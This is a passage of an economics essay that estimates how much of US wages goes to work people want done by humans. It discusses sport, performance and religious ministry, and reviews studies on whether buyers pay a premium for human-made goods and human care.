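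The 12% figure also depends partly on the sample size. Each occupation had 25 ratings, so the confidence intervals are wide. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, an occupation would need an average of about 4.6 to qualify. A larger survey would probably have put more occupations in both the off-limits group and the group that people are happy to automate.

### From occupations to wages

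The abstract and Harvard's summaries don't give the off-limits occupations' share of wages. That share could be far from 12%, because occupations vary so much in size. There are 4.3 million home health and personal care aides but 2,120 astronomers. According to the abstract, occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more, but childcare workers earn $35,030 on average, about half the national average.

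The table below gives a rough estimate. It starts with the seven occupations named above as off limits, taking "artists" to mean fine artists, and adds some large occupations that fit the abstract's description of caregiving and therapy. These additions are guesses, since any of them may not have met the survey's threshold.

| Occupations | Total pay per year | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy, childcare workers, marriage and family therapists, administrative law judges, athletes, funeral directors, fine artists | $34.6 billion | 0.3% |
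| Home health and personal care aides | $155.5 billion | 1.4% |
| Nursing assistants | $61.9 billion | 0.6% |
| Mental health and substance abuse counselors | $31.7 billion | 0.3% |
| Preschool teachers | $20.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Clinical and school psychologists | $14.9 billion | 0.1% |
| **Total** | **$319.2 billion** | **2.9%** |

The total depends heavily on whether a few large occupations are counted. Leaving out home health and personal care aides would lower it to 1.5%, and adding registered nurses would raise it to 6.1%. A better estimate should probably start with how people feel about these two jobs, since all the athletes and clergy in the wage survey together make up less than 0.1% of wages.

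The 2.9% also includes all of these workers' pay, even for tasks that a client might happily leave to a machine. An aide, for example, spends much of the day lifting, washing and cooking. According to SUFE, about 94% of respondents favored using current AI to help human workers, so opposition to replacing people doesn't seem to extend to every task they do. The figure would be lower if it counted only pay for the tasks that clients want a person to do.

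### At what size would it change the answer?

If AI gets no credit for human-provenance work, the choice of denominator matters only in a range just below 50%, half as wide as that work's share of the total. For each estimate, that range is:

| Estimate | Share of wages | Range in which the choice matters | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, as recorded | 0.2% | 49.9% to 50% | 0.1 points |
| Narrow, with generous corrections | 0.7% | 49.7% to 50% | 0.3 points |
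| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.7% | 49.2% to 50% | 0.8 points |
| Middle | 2.9% | 48.5% to 50% | 1.5 points |
| Broad | 27% | 36.3% to 50% | 13.7 points |

Ordinary disagreements about what AI can do matter more in all but the last row. Software developers earn 2.3% of all wages, so two people who disagree about whether AI outperforms developers will be 2.3 percentage points apart on coverage. That is more than the full width of the range for the middle estimate.

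With the broad estimate, the decision to count or exclude relational work could easily determine whether an AI qualifies as AGI. An AI that outperformed humans at 40% of all work would fall short of the halfway mark if the relational sector counted, and would reach 55% if it didn't. But this assumes that AI gets no credit for any nursing, teaching or cooking, however well it does them. If only a tenth of the pay in that sector is for having a human do the work, the range in which the decision changes the result shrinks to 1.4 percentage points.

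Human-provenance work would have to make up 10% of wages for the range to be even 5 points wide. Ten percent of wages is about $1.08 trillion a year, slightly more than the combined wages of all the doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other healthcare practitioners in the wage survey.

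## Why do sport, live performance and religious ministry call for a human?

Athletes, performers and clergy earn well under 1% of US wages, but their jobs are the clearest examples of work that a better machine might still be unable to take over. Sometimes the work requires a human by definition, which is called a constitutive requirement. A robot that runs 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt doesn't take his record, because the record is for humans. In other cases people merely prefer a human. A robot can give a sermon even if the congregation would rather listen to a person, and a good enough robot might change their preference.

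### What the rules of a sport require

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an influential account of how rules create games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), Suits held that every game has four elements:

- There is a goal that someone could reach without playing, such as getting a golf ball into a hole.
- Players can use only certain means to reach it. Golfers can't carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
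- Constitutive rules set those limits, and without them there would be no game.
- Players accept the rules just so that they can play.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A sport is a game of physical skill with a wide and stable following.

A better result isn't always a better product. Marathon runners could cover the distance much faster on bicycles, but the race exists only because they agree not to. A machine that finishes sooner doesn't improve the marathon, because nobody needs the distance covered faster.

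Suits's definition doesn't require the players to be human, though, and the encyclopedia accepts that computers can play games like chess. A machine might lack the attitude toward the rules that the definition requires, but that depends on disputed claims about machine minds. I doubt this is why soccer fans want human players. They would probably still want them even if philosophers agreed that robots could have that attitude.

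In sport, the human requirement comes from rules about who may enter. Boxing has weight classes, and a heavyweight can't be the flyweight champion even if he could knock out every flyweight. "Human" works like another such class. Its boundary can be hard to draw. The encyclopedia cites the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on prosthetic legs, as a case that complicated the distinction between able-bodied and disabled sport.

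Some of Suits's critics object that written rules alone don't make a game. They seem right about the requirement that athletes be human. If an athletics federation changed its rules to admit robots, most fans would presumably still regard the fastest human as the real champion.

### Robots that outrun people

Twenty-one humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside human runners in Beijing in 2025, and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Operators had to guide them throughout, and every finisher took more than two and a half hours (China Today, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). In April 2026 more than 100 teams took part, and the winning robot steered itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon a month earlier (Global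 Times, 2026, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*).

In August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 meters at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds, faster than Bolt's 9.58. The best robot time at the previous year's games was over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

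The robots' runs did not change the human records. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) covered an earlier run of 9.39 seconds at the same games and still gave Bolt's time as the men's world record. 666 teams came to compete for separate robot titles.

These machines have been faster than people for less than a year, so it's too early to know whether they will draw spectators or sponsors away from human racing. Cars have been faster for more than a century without doing so, but they don't resemble human runners as these machines do.

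### Chess after the engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Professional chess has survived, which suggests that people value chess players for more than the quality of their moves.

It has grown instead. Chess.com, the largest online platform, had 1 million members in 2010 and 10 million in 2014, according to its *Chess Stats* page. It passed 250 million in early 2026, the company announced in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Most of those accounts can't be very active, since the investment firm CVC reported 10 million daily users when it announced a stake in the company. Even so, people played 23,035,551 games against one another on the site on February 17, 2026, according to *State of Chess*. That count excludes games against bots, though any of the players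 could have chosen a bot stronger than their human opponent.

Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 in prize money for first place in chess at the 2025 Esports World Cup, an event that a free program could have won easily. Players may not take moves from such a program during a game, and anyone who secretly does so risks a ban, even though they play better chess. This is close to a pure test of provenance, because the moves are just as good but lose their value once people learn where they came from.

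The growth doesn't prove that engines were harmless to chess, because too much else changed. Internet access spread, the pandemic kept people at home, and in late 2020 Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy. Front Office Sports reported that Chess.com gained 2.8 million users that November, and that more than 70,000 people watched a single online match between Carlsen and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave the next month. The boom is still suggestive, because many of the newcomers seem to have taken up the game after watching a story about a person. Whatever caused the growth, demand for human players has survived almost three decades of machine superiority.

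### Work in sport that machines have taken over

Machines have replaced people in other parts of sport with much less trouble. Chess players now use engines to prepare openings and check their games afterward. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, after 147 years.

Some people missed the line judges, and the French Open kept its own that year. But the main complaints at Wimbledon were about whether the electronic line-calling system worked. Someone switched it off by mistake during a match on Centre Court, so it missed several calls, and some players said they couldn't hear its calls. A more reliable and louder system would fix these problems, whereas improving a robot player would not satisfy a fan who had paid to see Carlos Alcaraz.

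The requirement for a human therefore protects the players, but not everyone who works around them. In the US wage figures, coaches and scouts as a group earn several times as much as athletes, but their position is much less secure because a team could take its tactics from a computer and still win the league.

### What do audiences at a performance pay for?

A play or concert usually has no rules about who may perform. If robots acted *Hamlet* well, the audience would still have seen *Hamlet*, whatever they thought of the cast. Most live performance therefore has no constitutive requirement for a human performer, and whether it needs one depends on what the audience came for.

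Risk can be part of the appeal. A tightrope walker holds a crowd's attention because a fall could be fatal, a risk a robot would not face. Effort can also matter. For about a century, player pianos have been able to play passages too fast for human hands, yet people still buy tickets to hear a pianist get through a difficult concerto. Audiences may also identify with a human performer. Korinek says the audience at a robot ballet is unmoved because it does not identify with the dancers.

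The importance of physical presence is harder to judge. ABBA Voyage, a show that opened in London in 2022, uses digital versions of ABBA's four members, and audiences pay concert prices to see them. But the figures copy the movements of real people and a live band plays alongside them, so the show is weak evidence that people would pay to watch a machine with no human behind it. ABBA's fans are also attached to four particular people. Someone with a ticket to see Taylor Swift wouldn't accept another human singer either, so much of a star's fee is for being that person rather than for being human.

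The case for a human is much weaker in recorded music, where there is no risk, effort or presence to watch. In June 2025 a rock band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify. By July it had more than a million monthly listeners, and its creators acknowledged that they had used AI to compose and sing the songs.

That figure overstates demand for the band. Spotify subscribers pay nothing extra to hear a particular song, playlists may have reached people who never chose the band, and some people listened out of curiosity after the press suspected the music was AI-generated. Most of the million listeners might not have bought a concert ticket. Still, many people don't seem to mind who is singing when music is on in the background.

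Performance can also have entry rules. The Grammy Awards accept only human creators, so a machine can't win one however popular its songs are. But the rule covers only the prize, and listeners can still play the machine's songs.

### What Catholic doctrine requires

Some religious acts have stricter requirements than any sport. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, only a validly ordained priest can bring about the Eucharist, the sacrament in which Catholics believe bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. That rule doesn't mention machines, but the Vatican's rules on ordination and baptism exclude them. Only a baptized male can validly be ordained, and only a person can be baptized.

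The word "validly" makes this more than a preference, because Catholic law distinguishes an illicit sacrament, which takes place but breaks the rules, from an invalid one, which doesn't take place. Under that law, a robot that recited every word of the Mass perfectly would not consecrate the bread.

The requirement also excludes most humans, including deacons, laymen and all women. Other tasks are open to more people. Lay people can help to distribute communion, and in an emergency "any person with the right intention" can baptize. That rule probably still excludes a machine, because it requires both a person and an intention.

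A sports federation can change its entry rules by a vote, but the Catholic Church doesn't see itself as free to change its rules for the sacraments that way. The Code of Canon Law describes the sacraments as part of the "divine deposit", and only the Church's supreme authority can define what makes them valid.

In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged priests in Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV Tells Priests Not to Use AI to Write Homilies*. He argued that a brain needs exercise and that giving a true homily means sharing faith. A priest who ignored this advice would give a worse homily, in the pope's view, but the Mass would still be valid.

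### Religious work that machines already do

The Buddhist temple Kodaiji in Kyoto went further in 2019, when it introduced a robot preacher called Mindar, which delivers a 25-minute sermon based on the Heart Sutra. *What about spiritual needs*, a review of robots in spiritual care, describes a small talking robot in the form of a Zen Buddhist doll, designed to keep elderly people in Japan company. Perera and Athukorala (2025), in *AI in the House of God*, studied public reactions to AI-led worship, including an AI-generated sermon in Germany and a Sunday service that a Texas church created with AI.

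Study is even easier to share with a machine. A rabbi named Bogard, who teaches other rabbis to use AI, finds that arguing with it over a text gives a better understanding than working alone (Prichep, 2025). But Jews traditionally study the Talmud in pairs, and Bogard said the real purpose is to understand your partner, yourself and what it means to be human. The same rabbi can therefore welcome AI's help in interpreting a text and still want a human study partner.

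### The robot-preacher experiments

If preaching by machine is possible but unwelcome, the next thing to know is how unwelcome. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, ran three studies:

| Setting | People | Comparison | Effect of the robot or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodaiji temple, Kyoto | 398 visitors | Sermon by Mindar or by a human preacher | 68% gave money to the temple, against 80% |
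| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 visitors | Same sermon from a robot or a human | Smaller donations, by roughly a quarter |
| Online, United States | 274 Christians | Same written sermon, labeled as the work of an AI or a preacher | Religious commitment of 5.4 out of 10, against 6.4 |

The researchers in Kyoto gave each visitor 1,000 yen (about $8) for answering a survey and let them donate any of it. They couldn't assign people at random, and 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who saw the human. The two groups also heard different sermons. The gap in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but this is the weakest of the three designs.

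The Singapore study kept the words of the sermon the same and randomly chose which days would have the robot. This is a much better design, but two weeks gave it only about 14 days to assign, so the evidence is weaker than 239 visitors might suggest. The robot may also simply have been a duller speaker. The figure of a quarter in the table comes from the coefficient in the paper's statistical model.

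The online study comes closest to a test of provenance, because both groups read the same sermon, written by one of the researchers, and only the label changed. The study is limited because people only imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship, and no money changed hands.

People also rated the machine as less credible in all three studies. In Kyoto, for example, Mindar scored 3.12 out of 5 and the human preacher 3.51. Part of this gap is almost automatic, since one of the questions was whether the preacher believes the message, and most people assume that a robot believes nothing. Jackson and colleagues think robots lack credibility because followers look for sacrifices that show sincere belief, such as fasting or celibacy, and a robot has nothing to give up. In the online study, people's view that the AI had less of a mind accounted for its lower credibility.

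The robot reduced the number of donors at the Kyoto temple by about a seventh, but most people who heard it still gave something. This penalty might shrink if people came to think of machines as having minds, and the online study took place before ChatGPT's release.

Later research suggests that people are more open to spiritual and moral advice from AI. In a November 2025 Barna Group poll of 1,514 US adults, 30% of respondents and 34% of practicing Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Christianity Daily. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 US adults in two studies and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33.

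This was mostly because religious people sought moral advice more often from all kinds of sources, including those unrelated to religion or AI. They may therefore be consulting chatbots in addition to their clergy. Neither result contradicts the robot-preacher studies, because asking a chatbot a private question is quite different from sitting in a temple while a robot preaches.

### Which parts of each job are closed to machines?

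Sorting the work by task gives a rough division:

| Job | Closed by rule or belief | Possible for a machine, but people tend to prefer a human | Little objection to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Competing for human titles and records | Exhibition matches | Analyzing opponents |
| Performer | Prizes reserved for humans, shows by a named star | Live music, theater and dance | Background music |
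| Catholic priest | Celebrating the Eucharist, absolving sins | Preaching, comforting the bereaved | Background research, parish accounts |

The closed column matters most for athletes. Almost all of a sprinter's income depends on competing against other humans, since nobody would pay for the training without the races. A priest earns one salary for all the work in the row, and the sacraments may take only a few hours a week. Most working musicians and actors have almost nothing in the closed column, so their pay depends on how much more an audience will pay to see a person rather than a machine.

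## Do buyers pay more for human-made goods and human care?

Like most musicians and actors, people who work in craft and care have little protection from rules or doctrine, so their pay may also come to depend on how much extra buyers will pay for human work. People generally say they would pay more, but the results are mixed when real money is at stake. Bidders offered less for art prints they thought involved AI, but readers of a short story and players of computer games didn't pay extra for a human author or designer. Almost none of the evidence on care involves real money.

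### What people say they would pay

The weakest evidence comes from asking people whether they would pay more. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. The question was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show how much more, and nobody had to pay anything. Before asking, the researchers also showed people samples of art with visible signs of the maker's effort, which probably made effort seem more important than it would in a shop.

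### The same item with a different label

Provenance tests give better evidence, although most of them use imaginary purchases.

*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015), a classic paper that predates generative AI, found across four studies that people liked products more when they were described as "handmade" instead of "machine-made". The researchers' main explanation was that handmade things seem to contain love, and it held up when they controlled for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. People would pay more for a handmade gift if they wanted to convey love than if they wanted the best-performing product.

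The effect may also be limited to some buyers. In a more recent experiment, people imagined buying a gift for a loved one. They all saw a photo of the same mug, but some read that it was handmade and others that it was machine-made. QUT's *Made with Love* reports that the handmade label raised the price people would pay only among those who weren't strongly "doer" personalities.

*Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2021) tested whether people care more about a human maker when a product expresses something about its owner. In one experiment, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed. They read that a person and a robot would give identical results, then marked their preference on a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (person). The average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one,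 so students leaned toward the person in both cases, but more strongly when getting a tattoo.

In another experiment, 322 people imagined being a doctor who wanted a poster of a skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. Machines printed all the posters, and only the designer differed. On a seven-point scale, the preference for a human designer over an algorithm was 2.08 points for decoration and 1.05 for teaching. In a third experiment, with 201 people, participants preferred human-made eyeglass frames at the same price but had no clear preference about the lenses.

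Granulo and colleagues think this is because people want expressive things to be unique and expect robots to make identical copies. In the eyeglasses experiment, the wish for something unique helped explain the difference between frames and lenses, while love and quality did not. People might therefore mind a robot less if it made every pair of frames different. All the choices were hypothetical, and the robots and algorithms existed only in the descriptions.

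Labels have similar effects on art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and thought it less creative and valuable, after reading that AI had made it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people saw more creative value in a work labeled as human-made when they compared it with works labeled as AI-made instead of other human-made works. According to Columbia Business School, people didn't value the same piece more highly when nobody mentioned AI. A human label may therefore add little value until buyers see plenty of AI work beside it.

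With music, the effect seems to depend on the genre. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, describe two experiments from 2024. In the first, telling people that AI had made electronic dance music didn't lower their ratings. In the second, people heard both human-made and AI-generated songs, but only some listeners learned which were which. People were keener to hear the AI songs again, but learning that AI had made a song made them less keen to do so and lowered the amount they would pay to listen. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. The full paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, reports samples of 425 and 1,248 German speakers.

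For pop, this is a provenance premium, because the song's value fell even though the song itself didn't change. But the AI songs started with an advantage, so a human musician could benefit from the premium and still lose the sale. A false label can also have an effect. In experiments by Wu and Holmes, listeners engaged less deeply with music labeled as AI-composed even when a human had composed it (Music Business Worldwide, *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*).

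### Do people who say they prefer a human pay for one?

Ratings and payments can differ a great deal. In December 2024, Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans a short biography of the author Jason Brown and part of a story described as typical of his work (*AI Bias for Creative Writing*, 2025). Half also read that ChatGPT had written the story, while the others could assume that Brown had. Both groups read the same story, written by GPT-4, now a very old model.

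The story broke off in the middle. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. Abel and Johnson later drew a price at random and held people to their answers.

Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role thought the story was less authentic and more predictable, and rated its overall quality 0.28 standard deviations lower. But both groups offered about 18 cents for the ending, differing by only 0.2 cents. The time they were willing to spend copying text differed by about 2 seconds.

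Afterward, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even in this group, the label had made almost no difference to what people offered. That is a good reason to distrust the 72.9% figure from the student survey.

Abel and Johnson acknowledge an important weakness in the experiment. People halfway through a story may want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, but they might be less willing to start a novel labeled as AI-written. Participants also decided in private, whereas some people buy human-made work partly to be seen supporting it.

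### Why does it matter if there is only one copy?

The best evidence that people will pay extra, in real money, for human-made work comes from art prints. Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas ran an auction in which the best strategy was to bid what a print was really worth to you. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that people bid less for artwork they believed involved AI. Even a little AI involvement lowered bids surprisingly far, as if it had contaminated the whole work.

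Mandel and Imas also varied how many copies of a print existed. Imas reports that a human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21%. Being the only copy therefore raised the human-made print's value relative to the AI-made print's by about 19% (1.44/1.21), whatever their starting values.

Earlier experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz help explain why people value exclusivity. People offered roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. They seem to have simply enjoyed having something that others couldn't.

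Imas thinks buyers pay more for human-made prints because an AI picture never feels unique, since the system could always make another. This premium passes the provenance test, because the value depends on who made the print. But part of it is for scarcity, which buyers associate with human makers even though a painter can paint the same picture twice. That part might not last, because an AI company could perhaps find a convincing way to guarantee that it won't make a picture again.

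Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses and therapists. This is plausible because a nurse's attention is scarce in a way that a chatbot's isn't, but the auction tested only prints.

### A market for computer games

The most thorough test with real payments found no premium. In the summer of 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market for computer games, with 1,025 Americans in three studies:

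- In the first, 296 people designed games and then bought games from one another.
- In the second, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals designed games.
- In the third, 549 new people bought games from the first two studies.

Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a simple version of Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For the AI-designed games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a single instruction to the same agent. Sonnet couldn't test the game or send further instructions, so the human designers had an advantage.

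AI therefore wrote the code for every game on sale, including the "human" ones. The people contributed ideas and judgment about what would be fun.

Buyers tried the new game and the plain one, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new one for at least a minute. A spinner picked a random price. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and played the new game. Otherwise the buyer paid nothing and played the plain one.

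Under this rule, buyers do best by saying what the game is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 40 cents to a buyer. If the buyer says 60 cents, the spinner might land on 50, and the buyer would overpay. If the buyer says 20 cents, the spinner might land on 30, and the buyer would miss a bargain.

In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. In the third study, buyers also offered less for professionals' games than for the AI's, which they rated as more fun, more polished and more creative. But before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers had predicted that their own game would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals had predicted 17 cents.

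To test whether buyers would pay more for a game because a human designed it, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers, but not others, whether each game's designer was a human or an AI. If buyers valued human design, knowing this should have raised their offers for human-designed games relative to AI-designed ones. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know who the designer was, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference of 0.8 cents could easily be due to chance.

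Two checks support the result. Buyers who didn't know a game's origin couldn't guess it. On average, they gave AI-designed games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human-designed games a 58.2% chance. Buyers who did know the origin correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of games, so they had paid attention. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

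Still, the experiment can't rule out a small premium. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so buyers could have valued the human role at that much, or about a sixth of the average price of a human-designed game. A premium of that size would only have brought the human games roughly level with the AI's.

The result is also weak evidence about games made entirely by people, because buyers who knew the origin were choosing between games made by a person working with an AI and games made by an AI alone. In the print auction, even a little AI involvement lowered bids sharply. If game buyers reacted the same way, both types of game would already have lost most of any premium for human work, and the experiment would have found little difference between them. A test that included games coded by hand would show whether this happened.

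Conlon and Schwardmann note other limits of their study. The prices were small, people played for about a minute, and designing a game took minutes instead of weeks. They expect the findings to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but they are less sure about scientific research or about music and books, where a few stars dominate.

They also suggest that buyers might care more if they knew something about the designer. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) provide some support for this in *The value of making producers personal*, finding that personal information about a product's maker can raise what people will pay. But Abel and Johnson gave their readers a real author's name and biography, and those who thought he had written the story paid no more for it.

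### What do buyers choose in existing markets?

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it began to allow AI-generated images, which it labeled. Total sales rose, but the new images displaced human creators (Waikar 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). Many customers were evidently willing to buy images labeled as AI-generated.

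This evidence comes from ordinary purchases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who made the images, because the selection of images changed too. A customer might pay $2 extra for a human version of the same picture and still buy an AI picture that suits a brochure better. People buying pictures for brochures may also care less about the maker than people choosing art for their homes, which would fit what Granulo and colleagues found with the skull posters.

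Expensive AI art is often still the work of a human artist. Christie's 2025 auction *Augmented Intelligence* raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025), and more than a third of that was for a single work by Refik Anadol, an internationally known artist. The sale shows that collectors will accept AI as an artist's tool, but not how much they would pay for a picture made without an artist.

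### Do people want a human to care for them?

Most of the care experiments test written sympathy. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated those labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The difference appeared with several language models and was largest for replies that expressed shared feelings and care.

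Rubin and colleagues also found that participants gave lower ratings to "human" replies if they suspected that AI had helped. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human to reply when a chatbot could have answered immediately. Waiting means giving up time, so this is stronger evidence than a rating, but it doesn't translate easily into a price.

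People may choose a human even if they get a worse reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine events such as finding that their father had died. Participants then chose whether to receive a comforting message from a human or from ChatGPT-4o, an older model, and the messages were always truthfully labeled. Across three experiments with 543 people, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated ChatGPT's messages higher. The ratings gap was smaller in the third experiment, where the human messages came from trained crisis responders and other people selected for their skill.

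This preference is clear but not very strong. People chose the AI about 40% of the time when both options were free, so many might switch if the human cost much more. Better wording can also make up for a response being labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) summarizes an earlier study in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when they knew which was which.

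A message from a stranger is also very different from years of help with washing, dressing and eating. Someone might be happy with a chatbot's condolences and still want a human aide, or the reverse.

Job interviews, where people might also expect applicants to want a human, are a useful contrast. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes a large field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. In the main comparison, which covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI, the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying, at least in the short term. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

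The employer pays for an interview, and it mainly wants good hires. Some applicants may have disliked talking to a machine, but too few to cancel out the gains. In care, too, the payer is often someone other than the patient, such as an insurer, a government or an adult child. A patient's preference for a human creates a premium only if the payer is willing to spend more on it.

### How can buyers know that a human did the work?

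Buyers will keep paying a premium for human work only if they believe a human did it. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that AI will make human work more valuable in some markets by making everything else cheap, but that workers will benefit only if they can prove the work is theirs.

Suppose a bowl costs $8 more to make by hand than by machine, and customers would pay $10 extra if they were certain a human made it. An honest potter gains $2 per bowl. If other sellers then put "handmade" labels on machine-made bowls until customers believe only 60% of the labels are true, customers will pay only about $6 extra. The honest potter now loses $2 per bowl, while the cheats gain $6. As honest potters give up, the labels become even less reliable and the premium shrinks further.

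Buyers can't reliably tell whether a picture is human-made by looking at it. Chen and colleagues report that 11,123 people took an online test in late 2024 with 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People also tended to assume that their favorite picture was human-made. They judged it human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

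Even among the people who most disliked AI art, at least a third had a favorite piece that they believed was made by a human but was made by AI. A seller who doesn't mention AI may therefore collect the premium for human-made art without lying.

Requiring labels on AI work would help, but many works are made partly by humans and partly by AI. The EU's AI Act requires some labeling, but as Friedrichsen and colleagues point out, a musician can use AI for lyrics or backing music without a label if a human oversees the whole process. Many listeners might object to that if they knew. The experiments on prints and sympathetic messages suggest that buyers react badly to a small amount of AI help, or even the suspicion of it.

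For work done partly by AI, McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether the human's judgment, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. A novelist who uses AI to check spelling would pass this test, but a therapist who reads out a chatbot's advice probably wouldn't.

The proof buyers need also depends on the work. Buyers of a painting need to know where it came from, and therapy clients need to know that the therapist really took part. With a lawyer or doctor, the main issue may be who is legally responsible for mistakes.

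Proof that a human did the work can be faked or can invade privacy. Artists can film themselves working, and Sultana and colleagues found that such videos were the sign of effort people most often recognized. But AI can generate videos too, and recording a therapy session to prove that a human was present would invade the client's privacy. McGurk and Khachaturov want systems that protect privacy, allow independent checks and let workers take their credentials from one platform to another. They compare these systems to infrastructure because workers' pay would depend on them.

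Buyers can more easily verify that a human did the work when it is done in person, since a concert audience can see the pianist and a patient can see the nurse. This is much harder to verify for online writing, images, music and advice, so people who produce them could lose a premium that customers would gladly pay. A definition of AGI that measures work by what people pay for it would not count a preference that buyers can't act on.

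### Which goods and services have a premium?

The table gives the strongest evidence for each type of good or service. "Unknown" means these studies give no price for having a human do the work.

| Good or service | Strongest evidence | Provenance premium? |
|---|---|---|
| Art prints | Auction with honest bidding | Yes, and larger for a single copy |
| Handmade gifts | Same product, different label | Yes, when the gift is meant to show love |
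| Pop music | Willingness to pay, with and without disclosure | Yes |
| Electronic dance music | Ratings, with and without disclosure | Little or none |
| Short stories | Real money and time | None found |
| Simple computer games | Real money | None found, though a small one is possible |
| Marketplace images | Actual sales | Unknown, but not enough to protect human creators |
| Sympathetic messages | Choices and waiting times | People prefer a human, but the price is unknown |
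| Job interviews | Field experiment | Unknown, and the employer did better with AI |
| Nursing, childcare and long-term therapy | Opinion surveys | Unknown |

Buyers seem most likely to pay a premium for human-made goods when they want something to keep, to give to someone they love or to express who they are, and least likely when they want a few minutes of entertainment. This pattern is tentative because the goods differ in other ways and researchers didn't test them all with real money. Live events are also hard to compare with these goods. The smaller donations after robot sermons fit a preference for humans, but they aren't direct evidence of what buyers will pay.

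The biggest gap in the evidence is on paid care, which matters far more to the total than art does. Opinion surveys like Friis and Riley's can't fill it, and nobody seems to have offered families a choice between a human aide and an equally capable robot at different prices. Until recently, no such robot was available. An experiment of a few minutes wouldn't reveal much, so a useful trial would probably run for months, let families switch between the two, and record both what they paid and what the person receiving care wanted.

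## Why might its share of spending grow after automation?

Human-provenance work could take a larger share of spending after automation, even if no one values it more than they do now, because prices and incomes would change so much. Machine-made goods would get cheaper, so human work would cost more by comparison. People would also be richer on average, and they may spend a larger part of their budgets on human work once they have most of what machines can provide. Because of these changes, even a perfect measure of today's provenance premium wouldn't show how much people will spend on human-provenance work after automation.

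### The price effect

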